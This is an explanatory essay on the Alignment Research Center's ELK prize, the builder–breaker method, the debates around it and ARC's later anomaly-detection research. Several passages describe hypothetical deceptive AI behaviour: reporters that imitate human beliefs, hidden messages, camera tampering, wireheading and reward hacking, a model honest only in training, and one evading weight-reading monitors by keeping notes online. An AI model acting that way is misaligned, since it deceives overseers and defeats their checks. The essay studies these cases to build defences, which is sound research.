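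A commenter objected that this technique requires an absurd amount of computing resources. In 2017, researchers needed 23.5 minutes and 11.6 gigabytes to obfuscate a function that only checks whether 32 inputs are all true. An obfuscated version of a standard encryption function would take up 18 petabytes and take about 272 years to run once.

ARC's reply was that the expense multiplies the cost of the program by a fixed factor once the level of security is fixed. If the human simulator costs *S*, the direct translator costs *T*, and obfuscation multiplies cost by *k*, the bad reporter still wins whenever

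*kS* < *T*.

The rules let the breaker make *T* as large as necessary, so no fixed *k* is enough for the builder. ARC also expected much simpler scrambling to defeat the actual proposals. The commenter accepted this as a worst-case counterexample but still expected the strategy to work in practice, because the rest of a neural network has to be able to use its activations, so another network should be able to learn to read them. ARC agreed that a network could probably be trained to use a scrambled reporter, but said the builder also needs unscrambling a bad reporter to be simpler than getting from a direct translator to a human simulator.

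The disagreement is therefore mostly about how far apart *S* and *T* are in real models. This entry's conclusion could change if the gap is moderate, so a researcher who uses the catalogue to choose an experiment should treat it with caution.

### Why the entries were so similar

ARC had already considered the approaches in most submissions, and the winners also resembled one another. Of the 29 winning entries that ARC grouped by family, 16 (55%) tried to make the reporter useful to another AI.

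The entrants had all read the same report, the same nine features and the same advice, so they weren't working independently. ARC had suggested using an AI to help compute the loss in a way that was hard to cheat, and the largest family of proposals does roughly this. The rules also excluded proposals that the published counterexamples already defeated, so the remaining ones were bound to have something in common.

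Some of the convergence is harder to attribute to ARC's advice. Many entrants proposed using AI assistants or debate to produce better labels, although the ELK report had described a counterexample to that approach and the contest rules discouraged relying on better data. Others proposed extra sensors, which ARC had discussed in an earlier post. Another group proposed training many reporters and keeping those that agreed with each other. This can't help if none of the reporters is a direct translator. If training tends to produce a particular human simulator, the majority may also agree on the wrong answer.

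These entries suggest that some ideas still attract people after the problems with them have been published. That supports the view that newcomers repeat one another, but it gives less reason to expect that a published list will stop them. The results don't show whether the entrants misunderstood the counterexample, disagreed with it, or skipped that part of a long and difficult report.

ARC's way of sorting the entries may also exaggerate their similarity. It grouped proposals by the counterexample that defeated them, so two different mechanisms could end up in the same family. For example, a proposal that rewards help with guessing activations shares a weakness with one that rewards help with defending sensors, but the two might behave very differently in an experiment. The families ARC described covered about 90% of the submissions, which leaves out some 20 entries. Some of those may have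 been too confused to classify, but any unusual ideas would also be among them. ARC didn't post the full set of proposals, though it encouraged entrants to publish their own.

The contest results can't show whether proposals fell into the same families because of ARC's list of counterexamples or because of the problem itself. They also can't show whether the list improved the proposals. ARC was running a prize rather than a study, so it had no comparison group. It could have given half the entrants only a description of the diamond vault and the other half the full list. If both groups had produced the same families of proposals, the list couldn't have caused the similarity. If the group with the list had produced better proposals in the same amount of time, the list would have helped.

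There is one estimate of how much an entrant gained from reading somebody else's idea. In a comment on the announcement of the first-round winners by the Alignment Research Center, Dalrymple wrote that he would have been about half as likely to think of his proposal without an earlier comment by Scott Viteri. He suggested dividing his prize by Shapley value, a method that gives each contributor the average of what they add over every order in which they could have joined. If Dalrymple comes first, he adds half the expected value and Viteri adds the other half. If Viteri comes first, he adds nothing by himself and Dalrymple adds all of it. Viteri's share is

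(½ + 0) / 2 = ¼,

or $1,250 of Dalrymple's $5,000. This is a single person's guess about his own thinking, and it concerns a comment rather than a catalogue. It is still more direct evidence that publishing unfinished ideas speeds later work than the contest's totals can provide.

### Judging and its mistakes

The Alignment Research Center acknowledged that when judging proposals it had made "many fuzzy judgment calls", applied slightly different standards in the two halves of the contest, and no doubt made plenty of mistakes, which it didn't have time to correct. It warned that failing to win a prize was not a consistent sign of a proposal's value.

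The judging was fuzzy partly because it wasn't always clear when a counterexample was new. Several entrants replaced the ELK report's penalty on reading downstream parts of the predictor with a penalty on how many activations the reporter reads. ARC found a counterexample with the same structure as the report's, in which predicting what people will believe can take fewer activations than finding out the truth. ARC wasn't sure whether this counted as a new counterexample, and under the rules the answer could determine whether the entrant won a prize. Most of these proposals had other features that forced a more complicated counterexample, so ARC seldom had to settle the question.

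One entrant, apparently the anonymous winner listed as "P", disputed the verdict on his fifth proposal in the comments. Most proposals train a reporter to go from the predictor's state to an answer. His went in the other direction. It trained a model to generate the predictor's state *z* from a question *Q* and an answer *A*, and then found the best answer with Bayes' rule:

P(*A* | *Q*, *z*) ∝ P(*A* | *Q*) × P(*z* | *Q*, *A*).

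Suppose that before looking at the state, the model gives "safe" a probability of 99% and "stolen" 1%. If the state it observes is 1,000 times as likely after "stolen" as after "safe", the odds become

0.99 × 1 : 0.01 × 1,000 ≈ 1 : 10,

and the model answers that the diamond is gone. The entrant argued that honesty would be the easiest policy to learn. Given the answer "a diamond", an honest generator can simply produce the representation of a diamond. One that imitates people has to work out all the worlds in which a person would give that answer, including those where the person is mistaken.

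He first assumed that ARC had rejected the proposal because a reporter could randomise its answers. ARC told him that it had put the proposal in the family that rewards usefulness to another AI, and that it had been inconsistent about listing people more than once. He replied that hidden messages wouldn't help a model whose only objective was to match the true distribution of states, because encoding any message would make the match worse. After several more exchanges, ARC realised that it had been looking at his second submission throughout, not his fifth.

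ARC then agreed that the fifth proposal looked more promising than proposals that hidden messages could defeat, and suggested a different counterexample. The model might generate signs of undetectable tampering before it generates the diamond. It would then infer that the person who answered "safe" had probably been fooled, and would stop treating the answer as evidence about the diamond. ARC thought something like this would work but acknowledged that it hadn't yet described it formally. The entrant replied that the training data contained no such mistaken answers, so learning this behaviour wouldn't help the model, but he later withdrew his comment. The discussion ended there, unresolved.

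This is one dispute among 197 submissions, and it came to light only because the entrant understood his proposal well enough to keep arguing. It is a reason to treat the families as a list of ideas and objections rather than as 197 reliable verdicts. throwaway8238, who received no substantive feedback, similarly thought that entrants could infer very little from ARC's silence, because ARC had hundreds of submissions to process. They also argued that the problem as stated was unsolvable and that every promising family relied on an unstated assumption about how the AI works inside. ARC wasn't yet willing to relax the problem by allowing such assumptions.

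### Training and hiring

The Alignment Research Center wrote in the rules that a major purpose of the contest was to support people while they came to understand the problem well enough to contribute. It encouraged "dumb questions" and didn't intend to reward only ideas that were new to it. By this standard, an entrant who rediscovered a known proposal and learned why it failed had done something worthwhile, so the high degree of convergence among entries was less disappointing than it might seem.

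Karnofsky saw the contest mainly as a way for ARC to find people to hire. He said ARC then consisted of Christiano and one colleague, Mark Xu, and worried that good candidates would rule themselves out because they overestimated the experience they needed. He entered to understand the research better. He had almost no formal technical education, but had spent a lot of time discussing AI with Christiano.

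He estimated he spent 10 to 15 hours reading the report, thinking about it and getting feedback on a first batch of ideas. His winning proposals took about as long, for a total of 20 to 30 hours. If he had been eligible for the $15,000, he would have earned $500–750 an hour. He wasn't excited about his proposals as progress on alignment, but felt he now understood the report well enough to nitpick it.

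His case suggests that a determined outsider could learn to play the builder in less than a working week, at least with unusually good access to the people who wrote the rules. Other entrants got less out of it. In the comments on the Alignment Research Center's first-round results, one applicant described spending a lot of time "fumbling down (what seem to be) blind alleys", but said they had picked up some basics of modern machine learning.

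*ELK And The Problem Of Truthful AI* also mentions a trip to California to meet the other winners and a chance of a job at the Alignment Research Center (ARC). ARC's index of posts includes an archived page for a hiring round in early 2022. None of this shows how well the contest worked as recruitment. The announcements give the winners' names and some of the amounts, but not what the winners went on to do. Kumar and Maxwell, two of the four people paid for proposals made before the contest, were also among the winners, so at least some people kept working on the problem for a while.

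Even a complete record of the winners' careers would be hard to interpret, because people who can win such a contest may be likely to do good alignment research anyway. Comparing entrants who narrowly won a prize with those who narrowly missed one would be more informative. ARC's inconsistent standards would help, because they left the outcome for these entrants partly to luck.

### An earlier alignment prize

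Christiano had earlier helped run a broader contest, the AI Alignment Prize of 2017–2019, which accepted work on alignment in general and had no common list of broken proposals. Mowshowitz, Slepnev and Christiano reported in *From Announcement* that the first round drew more than 40 entries, far more than they had hoped for, and that they raised the prize money from $5,000 to $15,000. LessWrong, the forum where much of this research appears, has a record of all four rounds.

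| Round | Entries | Winners | Money |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40 | 6 | $15,000 |
| 2 | 37 | 5 | $15,000 |
| 3 | 12 | 2 | $10,000 |
| 4 | 10 | 4 | $20,000 |
| Total | 99 | 17 | $60,000 |

The LessWrong page lists the total as $50,000, but the rounds add up to $60,000. About 17% of entries won, almost the same share as in the ELK contest. That similarity means little, because in both contests the judges decided how good an entry had to be to win.

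The ELK contest attracted about twice as many entries as all four rounds of the older prize together, and entries for the older prize fell by three-quarters between its first and last rounds. A narrow problem with worked examples may be easier to enter than an open call for good research, since an entrant only has to make the next move in the builder–breaker game. But ARC also paid out more than four times as much money, and the field had grown in the meantime. LessWrong attributes the older prize's limits to its lack of prestige and to its taking up too much of the organisers' time.

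The Alignment Research Center (ARC) later ran a small contest on a precisely defined mathematical question and got a clearer answer. *Matrix completion prize results* reports useful submissions but no complete solution to either of two problems about filling in missing entries in a table of numbers. ARC paid three partial prizes of $500 and concluded that the problems were hard and that it probably wasn't overlooking a simple solution. Because anyone could check a proposed proof, outsiders' failure to find one was some evidence that the problems were hard. The outcome of the ELK contest, by contrast, also depended on which counterexamples ARC found plausible.

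## Wider use of the game and the dispute over early rejection, 2022–2023

The ELK contest spread the builder–breaker method because anyone who entered had to practise it. One entrant, who had recently moved to Berkeley to learn about AI safety, later reviewed the ELK report in the comments under ARC's announcement. They wrote that they had learned most from watching the method in action. Working out why a training strategy might produce a human simulator instead of a direct translator helped them understand some of the ways alignment is hard.

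According to the review, ELK was one of the main topics of conversation among AI safety people in Berkeley in January and February 2022. They discussed strategies over lunch and dinner and held weekend retreats on it. The reviewer guessed that at least 100 people had engaged with ELK, and quite plausibly more than 500. The reviewer had also persuaded a friend to come to Berkeley to work on it. The friend stayed and was later a research resident at the AI company Anthropic, working on a different safety topic.

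The reviewer's account is good evidence of what one person learned but weak evidence that the method sped up research. The reviewer can't know what they or their friend would have done otherwise, and people who got little out of the contest had less reason to write about it. The reviewer also had some sympathy for the worry that ELK had made people think less independently. Personal accounts are especially weak evidence on this question, because someone who never develops an alternative idea doesn't know what they missed.

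### A cooperative version of the game

In September 2022, the alignment researcher Abram Demski published *Builder/Breaker for Deconfusion*, an essay on what the game is good for. "Deconfusion" means making vague concepts, such as "agent" or "optimisation", clear enough to reason with.

Demski thought of the builder and the breaker as colleagues. The breaker tries to stop them from accepting a plan that would fail, and the builder tries to stop them from discarding one that would work. Since they want the same thing, the breaker should look for counterexamples that rule out as many similar proposals as possible.

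The game also becomes more formal as the plans improve. Early on, the builder might propose simply rewarding an AI for good behaviour, and the breaker can reply just as informally that the AI might seize control of the reward signal, which researchers call wireheading. Later, if the breaker can find only a small technical fault, that suggests the plan is plausible as stated and the builder now has to make it more precise. Along the way, both sides notice recurring terms that nobody can define, and these are good targets for deconfusion.

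Demski thought a newcomer to the alignment literature could understandably mistake a breaker's move for a confident prediction by researchers that AI systems will wirehead. The breaker claims only that rewards can't rule out wireheading, since an AI that wants what its designers want and an AI that wants high reward can behave identically during training. If a builder proposed a plan that relied on wireheading, the breaker would ask what happens if the AI doesn't wirehead.

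ARC accepted any plausible counterexample, however unlikely. In Demski's version, the builder can argue that a plan will probably work, and the breaker then has to consider how likely the counterexample is. His example is an argument that needs at least one of several coins to land heads. With 10 coins, the chance that they all land tails is 1 in 1,024, which may be too high if the result is a catastrophe, but with billions of coins the builder can ignore that chance.

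An unlikely counterexample can still be serious if there are many others like it. If a plan could fail in 50 independent ways, each with a probability of 1%, the chance that at least one of them happens is

1 − 0.99<sup>50</sup> ≈ 39%.

The builder can protect a plan by having several arguments for it. Demski suggested measuring a plan's "safety margin" by how many of its assumptions can be false without ruining the case for safety. His example has three assumptions and three arguments, each using a different pair of them. Any one assumption can fail and one argument still stands. If each assumption independently has a 90% chance of being true, a single argument holds 81% of the time, but at least one of the three holds with probability

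3 × 0.9² × 0.1 + 0.9³ ≈ 97%.

He warned that people could inflate the margin by counting arguments that they didn't find convincing.

Demski's example of a good late-stage plan was the quantilizer, an AI that limits how hard it optimises. It takes the actions that a trusted source, such as a person, might choose, keeps the best-scoring fraction *q*, and picks one of those at random, weighted by how likely the source was to choose it. If the source would cause a catastrophe with probability *p*, the quantilizer causes one with probability at most *p*/*q*. For a source with a one-in-a-million risk and a *q* of 1%, the limit is 1 in 10,000. The builder doesn't have to define a catastrophe, and the breaker knows to attack the assumption that the source is that safe.

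### Exercises for newcomers

John Wentworth, who posts on LessWrong as johnswentworth, turned the game into a training exercise in the summer of 2022 while teaching in MATS, a programme for people who want to do alignment research. He described his methods in *MATS Models*. In the exercise, which he called the "game tree of alignment", trainees list strategies, how each one fails, how to repair it, how the repair fails, and so on. When the tree gets too big to manage, they look for problems that come up in many branches. About 15 trainees wrote theirs as one huge nested list. Wentworth found it "delightfully chaotic", but many trainees complained that it was unmanageable.

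A document titled *Alignment Game Tree* has the same layout. One of its proposals is to have a model learn human values from unlabelled data and then use that model to reward another. The objections listed under it include how anyone would know that the first model had learned properly, and whether the second would generalise to superhuman intelligence. These objections aren't counterexamples by ARC's standard because they don't describe a world and a bad model. A reader who treats such a list as a catalogue of broken proposals may think a proposal has been defeated when it only faces unanswered questions.

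Wentworth hoped the exercise would save newcomers from wasting years on dead ends. As evidence, he pointed out that he, Christiano and another researcher, Scott Garrabrant, had all reached the problem of ontology identification by very different routes. He added that Christiano had reached it within months of adopting the builder–breaker method, after years on approaches that Wentworth considered dead ends.

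This evidence is weaker than it looks. Christiano was already collecting failure stories before 2018, and his 2020 post about inaccessible information contains much of the ELK problem, so it's hard to say when he adopted the method. Other researchers had described ontology identification years earlier, so the three may not have found it independently.

Wentworth estimated that a typical newcomer takes about five years to get from a bad first idea to plausibly useful work, and that the summer programme had saved the median trainee about three years. He called this impression "very tentative and subjective". The trainees had also argued in teams and spent three days practising how to predict what Wentworth or Yudkowsky would think of an idea, so even if the estimate is right, nobody can tell how much of the time saved was due to the game.

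In the comments, he suggested measuring progress by how often people change their projects or ideas, though he warned that the measure wasn't very robust. The measure makes sense if most first ideas are bad, but it also counts a trainee who gives up a good idea too early as a success. A high score therefore can't show that the game avoids premature rejection.

A written exercise for newcomers to AI risk, published in June 2023, gives more explicit advice about repairing proposals. In its running example, the builder proposes an "oracle", an AI that only makes predictions and therefore has no reason to act against people. The breaker replies that six months later a rival laboratory might build an AI that does act, and that the oracle as described would not prevent this. The builder then proposes asking the oracle which research programmes would be disastrous and how to persuade the people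 running them to stop. According to the instructions, a single serious flaw may not ruin a promising proposal, so participants should try a repair before starting again. The exercise uses the ELK report's names for the two roles. Its author learned only after writing it that Demski and Wentworth had described similar exercises.

Newcomers could also read Yudkowsky's *AGI Ruin* (2022), a list of reasons to expect artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI with broadly human-level abilities or better, to kill everyone. Yudkowsky had tried several times to organise these reasons well, but found that people had different ideas about why they would survive AGI and wanted different points addressed first. He settled for a "poorly organized list of individual rants".

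A catalogue of proposals and counterexamples avoids this difficulty because readers can start with the idea they already have. Its entries are also easier to dispute. For example, ARC's counterexample to penalising sudden changes in a reporter's answers depends on how the predictor stores facts, so a builder can look for a predictor that stores them differently. A general reason for pessimism may apply to proposals nobody has made yet, but it gives the builder less idea of what to change.

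### How much should one failure count?

moridinamael's comment that researchers abandon ideas for lack of a guarantee got a firm reply from Wentworth. He argued that a new field always contains surprises, so a strategy that fails at the first surprise will fail in practice. Newcomers often defend an idea by saying that a particular failure is unlikely. He thought they should ask instead how many other failures it represents, which is also the point of the calculation with 50 unlikely failures.

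Another commenter, Quintin Pope, thought alignment researchers dismissed useful ideas too quickly and often for the wrong reasons. His example was rewarding an AI when it gets a person to smile. He accepted that this was a terrible plan and would probably go wrong, but said nobody had clearly explained why it had to fail. Wentworth answered that researchers don't need proof. If an idea looks unlikely to work, he thought it best to move on, perhaps leaving one or two people to look at it more closely.

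That is sensible advice for one researcher, but it becomes riskier when many people rely on the same judgement. Suppose an idea would work, but anyone who examines it has an 80% chance of wrongly rejecting it. The chance that 20 people all reject it is about 1% (0.8<sup>20</sup>) if they examine it independently, but 80% if they all defer to one person. The commenter GeneSmith raised a similar concern about training programmes, arguing that a mistake in the conventional wisdom becomes harder to find once people have heard a plausible explanation for it.

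Radford Neal suggested that progress might depend on somebody noticing that a standard objection is wrong. He thought people would notice the error more easily if they read the objection in a paper than if they heard it from a mentor. Wentworth replied that he gave his trainees little feedback on their ideas so that they wouldn't defer to him. Neal's argument is a reason to prefer published catalogues to personal advice, if the entries explain the objections well enough for readers to check them.

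The commenter evhub disputed one of Wentworth's main examples of a bad idea, training an AI to help align other AI systems. evhub thought that the variants of this idea were reasonable directions but were whole research topics rather than solutions, so a counterexample to someone's first version would be a poor reason to abandon the topic.

### Turner's objection and Demski's reply

Alex Turner, an alignment researcher who posts as TurnTrout, made a more detailed case in the comments on *Builder/Breaker for Deconfusion*. He thought the game encouraged people to assume one speculative danger after another, until they were exploring "a tiny and contorted part of solution-space".

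Turner's example starts with a neural network that has learned by predicting data and imitating people. Its trainers then reward it for approaching a diamond. The breaker objects that the network may learn to model the process that gives out rewards and pursue reward instead of diamonds. Turner conjectured that the network wouldn't understand its own training in detail at this stage, but would already have a concept of a diamond. The first updates might therefore teach it to seek diamonds. Once diamond-seeking earned high rewards, further training would do little to strengthen other motivations.

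Turner accepted that this argument might be wrong. He complained that players of the game tended to conclude that basic reinforcement learning won't work, instead of asking which training conditions lead a network to model its feedback. Researchers could investigate that now by identifying the concepts that influence a network's decisions before reinforcement learning, and then seeing which ones the rewards connect to its behaviour.

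Demski replied that Turner had described a perfectly good move for the builder. He saw the game as a heuristic search, in which researchers explore the most promising branches first and go back to others when they get stuck. A counterexample should lower a branch's priority without ruling it out. If the breaker's objection depends on something researchers can test, the builder may test it next. Demski thought that people who treat counterexamples as knockdown arguments are playing badly, and he didn't see why the game itself should make them do so.

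Turner largely accepted this. He said he had been criticising the game as he imperfectly remembered people playing it, and agreed that most of his point was about resolving uncertainty through experiments.

Demski's reply defends the game well, but it defends catalogues less well. Two researchers playing together can remember that they set a branch aside because of one doubtful assumption. A later reader of ARC's contest results can see which proposals won prizes and find some comments about doubtful counterexamples, but the results include no estimate of how likely each counterexample is or advice about when to reconsider a strategy. That reader may rule out a branch that the original researchers meant to revisit.

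Demski and Turner still disagreed about how much experiments could establish. Demski compared testing current systems to guessing at the land beyond the next hill by looking only at this side. He also suspected that a large enough network would contain, by chance, some parts that already pursue reward, so training would have to select against them. Turner answered that this argument would apply to any loss function, even a perfect one, and that early training could strengthen many other motives instead.

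Demski said that a simplicity measure would basically solve his worry about deceptive AI if it reliably filtered out networks that model their own training and was compatible with everything else researchers wanted. He didn't think anyone had found such a measure. By this point, their general disagreement about method had narrowed to a specific question about what training favours.

Christiano was more optimistic about experiments than Demski. In a discussion with Gabriel Alfour of Conjecture in December 2022, he argued that before reward hacking became dangerous, researchers could almost certainly study it by experiment. In reward hacking, an AI earns reward in ways its designers didn't intend. He thought there was a better than 50% chance that researchers could also get an early look at AIs that only pretend to share their designers' goals, if such AIs turned out to be a problem. He recommended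 looking for methods with no particular reason to break just when failure becomes catastrophic.

Alfour doubted that laboratory results would hold for deployed models. For example, a method might detect dangerous plans by reading a model's weights, but a deployed model could start keeping notes on the internet, where the method wouldn't find them. The objection is useful because it includes a specific change that could make the method fail, and researchers could test that change by giving a laboratory model somewhere to keep notes.

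### One strategy worked through both ways

The difference matters for the contest strategy of training a series of reporters for gradually stronger predictors. In the contest example's invented units, this strategy keeps the reporter honest when each update takes 500 units. It fails when the predictor acquires a second, unrelated way of predicting, because translating that takes 11,000 units, while a human simulator takes only 10,000.

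A researcher who treats this as decisive drops the strategy and looks for one that can handle a predictor with two unrelated methods, perhaps by forcing the predictor to learn to convert between them. ARC has already answered that idea too, so the researcher tries something more elaborate, and the breaker looks for a counterexample to it. Every step follows ARC's rules, but Turner would worry that each one takes the researcher further from anything they could learn from a real model.

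Turner's question leads to a different next step. The honest reporter survives as long as

largest update in the series < 10,000 units.

The researcher can then ask what determines the largest update. Using more predictors makes each update smaller if the translation grows smoothly by 20,000 units in total, but it doesn't help if 11,000 units arrive at once with a new method.

| How the translation grows | Largest update with 40 predictors | Largest update with 80 predictors |
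|---|---|---|
| Smoothly | 500 | 250 |
| With a sudden new method | about 11,000 | about 11,000 |

The researcher could train a small predictor in a simulated world, where they know the right answers, and save 40 versions of it during training. They would adapt an honest reporter from each version to the next and count the labelled examples this takes, as a rough measure of the size of the update. Then they would repeat this with 80 versions. If the largest update falls by about half, the translation is probably growing smoothly in that predictor. If it barely falls, they have found something like the breaker's sudden change in a trained model, and can examine what the predictor learned at that point.

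On Demski's reading, the researcher doesn't have to run this experiment immediately. They would compare the effort it takes and its likely value with work on other branches, and record that this branch depends on whether predictors acquire new methods suddenly. They would return to this branch if the others failed or if somebody found an easy way to measure the updates.

A smooth result wouldn't satisfy ARC, since a larger predictor could still make a sudden jump. But by repeating the test on predictors of different sizes, the researcher could learn how the jumps change with size. The counterexample is useful here because it shows what to measure. Without it, a researcher might only check whether the final reporter answered correctly, and would learn much less from a failure.

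### Whether to relax the problem

Mark Xu, who co-wrote the ELK report, explained the position of the Alignment Research Center (ARC) in the comments on its contest results. After about nine months, he thought ARC had mostly ruled out a solution by some simple trick but hadn't found anything like a core obstruction. He put the chance of a full worst-case solution at perhaps a third. He said ARC was unlikely to relax the problem until it found a counterexample that looked like a fundamental reason the original version was impossible. He added that it would probably continue until its reasons for optimism proved mistaken or it had gone a long time without tangible progress.

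A commenter replied that this policy "locks out the most promising directions for solving it". Many different models usually fit the same training data, so a builder has to assume something about the structure of models to choose among them. No such assumption can hold for every model the breaker might imagine. The commenter concluded that requiring a strategy to work for all models rules out the assumptions it needs.

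Penalising sudden changes in a reporter's answers, for example, might work for predictors in which similar internal states always represent similar situations, but not for predictors that store facts as sentences. ARC's policy is to keep looking for a strategy that works for both kinds. If ARC relaxed the problem, it could study the first kind first, and then see whether developers could train useful predictors of that kind.

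There is a good argument for Xu's order of work. A fundamental obstruction would show which assumption a solution needs. A researcher who relaxes the problem earlier has to guess at the assumption, and may choose one that makes the problem easy but is false for the systems that matter. Xu also had reason to keep trying for a full solution, having given it a one-in-three chance, because it wouldn't depend on what future models turn out to be like.

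But people may never recognise an obstruction, and "a long time" doesn't give ARC a clear stopping point. The contest entrant who reviewed the report for ARC's readers asked what ARC would do if it expected AGI in two years and still had no worst-case solution. The entrant would have preferred to rank proposals by how much each reduces the chance of disaster. By that measure, a strategy that works in 60% of plausible worlds is much better than one that works in 10%, although both fail ARC's test.

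ARC's small team could reasonably pursue the worst case while other groups tried easier versions of the problem. But according to the same review, the ELK report strongly influenced how a new group of researchers approached alignment, partly because they had few other concrete problems to work on. The worst-case standard may therefore have guided many people who would have learned more from an easier version.

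## ARC's own research after the prize, 2022–2026

ARC's researchers used the builder–breaker method more than anyone. In the forecasts described earlier, Christiano gave a 50% chance that a worst-case solution to ELK exists, and Xu later gave a one-in-three chance of a full solution. By the autumn of 2026, ARC had published neither a solution nor a convincing argument that none exists.

Neither forecast had a deadline, so neither has failed, and the lack of a solution is only weak evidence against them. Suppose that if a solution exists, ARC had a 40% chance of finding it in its first few years. Christiano's 50% should then fall to

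0.5 × 0.6 / (0.5 × 0.6 + 0.5) = 37.5%.

Later forecasts are lower, but they concern whether ARC's research plan will work. David Matolcsi, a former ARC researcher, reported in 2025 that his colleagues usually gave their ambitious plans a 10–20% chance of success. Christiano put ARC's chance closer to 10% than 50%, according to BetaKit's *Pioneering safety researcher Paul Christiano unpacks AI’s “dangerous moment”* (2026). A solution could exist without ARC finding it, so his lower estimate is compatible with 50% in 2021. In *One of AI’s most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm*, Christiano and Wiblin (2026) now present the work as a theoretical backup in case today's alignment methods fail completely, which can be worth having even if it is fairly unlikely to succeed.

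### Asking why the diamond is on camera

ARC's later research grew out of the ELK report's suggestion to ask why a reporter's answers are consistent. By the end of 2022, ARC had developed this into an approach called mechanistic anomaly detection. It starts with cases in which the diamond appears on camera and really is in the vault. An algorithm finds why the predictor forecasts a diamond in those cases. When the vault's AI proposes a new plan, the algorithm checks whether the predictor forecasts a diamond for the same reason, and raises an alarm if the reason is different.

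The reason has to come from the model's weights and inputs. The model forecasts diamonds because its trainers rewarded accurate forecasts, but that is equally true when a thief has hacked the camera.

ARC's *Finding gliders in the game of life* uses a small example to show how the reason for a correlation can reveal an object inside a model. The object is a glider, a five-cell pattern that moves diagonally across the Game of Life grid. One sensor sits at (25, 25) and another at (75, 75). A glider takes four steps to move one cell diagonally, so it covers the 50 cells between the sensors in 200 steps. In every training case, the second sensor goes off 200 steps after the first because a single glider has hit both.

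Someone could produce the same readings by sending two gliders with the right timing. A person who saw only the readings couldn't tell the difference, and a reporter that imitates that person would give the same answer in both cases. But with two gliders, the usual explanation, that the object at the first sensor travelled to the second, is false.

The general version uses a function *f*, such as the predictor's confidence that the diamond will appear on camera. The algorithm has to explain how far *f* is from its average on a new input *x*\*:

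*f*(*x*\*) − average of *f* on the training cases.

If the average is 60% and the new plan gets 95%, there are 35 percentage points to explain. An extra guard might account for 30 of them in a way that also occurred in training. But if familiar causes account for only 5, the other 30 come from something new. Whether an input raises an alarm therefore depends on how the model processes it, not on how unusual it looks.

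This approach is meant to avoid the human simulator. It doesn't require people to label the diamond's location in difficult cases, so there is nothing for a reporter to imitate. It also doesn't require anyone to translate the predictor's concepts into human ones, which helps with ontology mismatch. If a robber swaps the diamond for an atom-for-atom copy, the picture stays the same, but not for the usual reason that the original atoms stayed where they were.

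The trainers still need to know that the first collection contains no hidden tampering, and they need a way to allow harmless new behavior. If the vault's AI moved the diamond to a stronger cabinet and showed it to the camera through a mirror, the diamond would be safe, but the light would reach the camera by a new route. A detector that flagged every such change would stop the AI from doing anything new. An ARC researcher who replied to Matolcsi in 2025 said false alarms were among the objections that worried him most.

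The Alignment Research Center hoped that the same method would catch an AI that behaves well only during training. Its example is a model that wants to produce paperclips and makes accurate forecasts in training because it expects to be shut down otherwise, but gives false ones once deployed to help a robot rebellion. Its forecasts vary in training because its beliefs vary, while its decision to be honest stays fixed, but in deployment they vary because of its strategy. Filan (2023) introduced an interview with Xu on the subject by asking whether people could detect bad behaviour without knowing exactly what it looks like.

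A breaker can ask what happens if the model also lies sometimes during training. Lying would then be part of the normal reason, and the detector might accept later lies. The builder would have to show that such lies would be caught and kept out of the training cases, which brings back some of the difficulty of supervising a model that knows more than its overseers.

### Reasons without proofs

Mechanistic anomaly detection needs a definition of a reason for a model's behavior. The Alignment Research Center (ARC) didn't expect anyone to prove that a detailed physical simulation keeps diamonds in place, which counted against the obvious choice of defining a reason as a proof. The ELK counterexamples allow the predictor to be as large as the breaker likes, so a method that depends on proofs would probably fail on the models ARC worried about.

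ARC's alternative was the heuristic argument, which gives a best estimate that later arguments can change. In November 2022 it released *Formalizing the presumption of independence*, a paper on how to make such arguments precise. ARC called this open problem central to its approach to ELK at the time.

Mathematicians use a heuristic argument to estimate how common twin primes are. These are pairs of primes that differ by 2, such as 11 and 13. Near one million, about 1 number in 13.8 is prime. If *n* and *n* + 2 were prime independently of each other, both would be prime about once in

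13.8² ≈ 190 numbers.

Noticing that *n* and *n* + 2 are either both odd or both even doubles the estimate, to 1 in 95. Accounting for divisibility by 3 multiplies it by ¾, which lowers it to about 1 in 127. Doing the same for all the other primes gives roughly 1 in 145, close to what people find by counting. Nobody has proved that there are infinitely many twin primes, but the argument gives a good reason to believe it. Each correction accounts for a specific connection that the first estimate ignored.

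An explanation of a neural network might similarly start by treating parts of the computation as independent, then list the connections needed to account for the network's behaviour. ARC believes that every surprising mathematical fact has an explanation of this kind that isn't much longer than a statement of the fact. It calls this the no-coincidence principle.

The principle already has a possible counterexample. The Hadamard conjecture says that for every multiple of 4, a square grid of that width can be filled with +1s and −1s so that any two rows agree in exactly half their places. Mathematicians overwhelmingly expect it to be true, but ARC couldn't find a simple heuristic argument for it. Matolcsi (2025) wrote in *Obstacles in ARC's agenda* that ARC was more or less committed to believing that the conjecture is either false or has a simple explanation that everyone has missed. Such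 an explanation may exist, but the case shows how hard the principle is to refute, because its defenders can always say that people haven't looked hard enough, much as a breaker in the ELK game can keep insisting that humans couldn't learn something.

In late 2022, ARC devoted about a third of its research to defining explanations and another third to using them to detect anomalies. The remaining problem was finding explanations for actual models, and ARC thought there was a good chance this would be impossible. ARC continued to use the builder–breaker style in this work. *Can we efficiently explain model behaviors?* discusses counterexamples and obstructions that might prevent ARC from finding explanations. ARC suspected that any that blocked its own plans would also block mechanistic interpretability, the more common approach to understanding what a network's parts do.

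### A former researcher plays the breaker

Matolcsi worked at ARC from October 2023 to January 2025 and left because he had come to doubt the plan. ARC supported him in publishing his doubts. He warned that he had never fully understood how Christiano and Xu thought about the plan, so some problems he called unsolved might have answers he had missed.

Matolcsi's main worry was what he called empirical regularities. GPT-2, an early language model, follows "Barack" with "Obama". The explanation is in American political history, which isn't in the network, so the algorithm should treat the pattern as a brute fact about the training data. But if it also treats "the model behaves nicely when asked to" as a brute fact, it will never detect that the model is only pretending. Matolcsi couldn't see how to decide which regularities the algorithm should accept without explanation.

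At the time, ARC planned to give its algorithm for explaining a model's behavior a limited computing budget and a score that rewarded it for explaining the most important things first. Matolcsi's test case is a model that has learned that apples fall and that the Moon orbits the Earth, but not that gravity causes both. If the score rewarded deep explanations, the algorithm might use up its budget rediscovering Newton's theory of gravity before it reached any deception by the model. If the score didn't reward depth, the algorithm might stop at the explanation that the model "behaves nicely".

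Another of his cases returns to the diamond. People often explain events by what somebody wants. A customer can explain why a shop has food by saying that competent employees want the shelves full, without knowing where the employees bought it. An explanation of an AI's plan will probably need similar steps when the plan involves people or other AIs. But "a very competent AI wants the camera to show a diamond" explains the picture equally well whether the AI guards the diamond or hacks the camera. This is much like the original ELK counterexample, with a bad explanation in place of a bad reporter.

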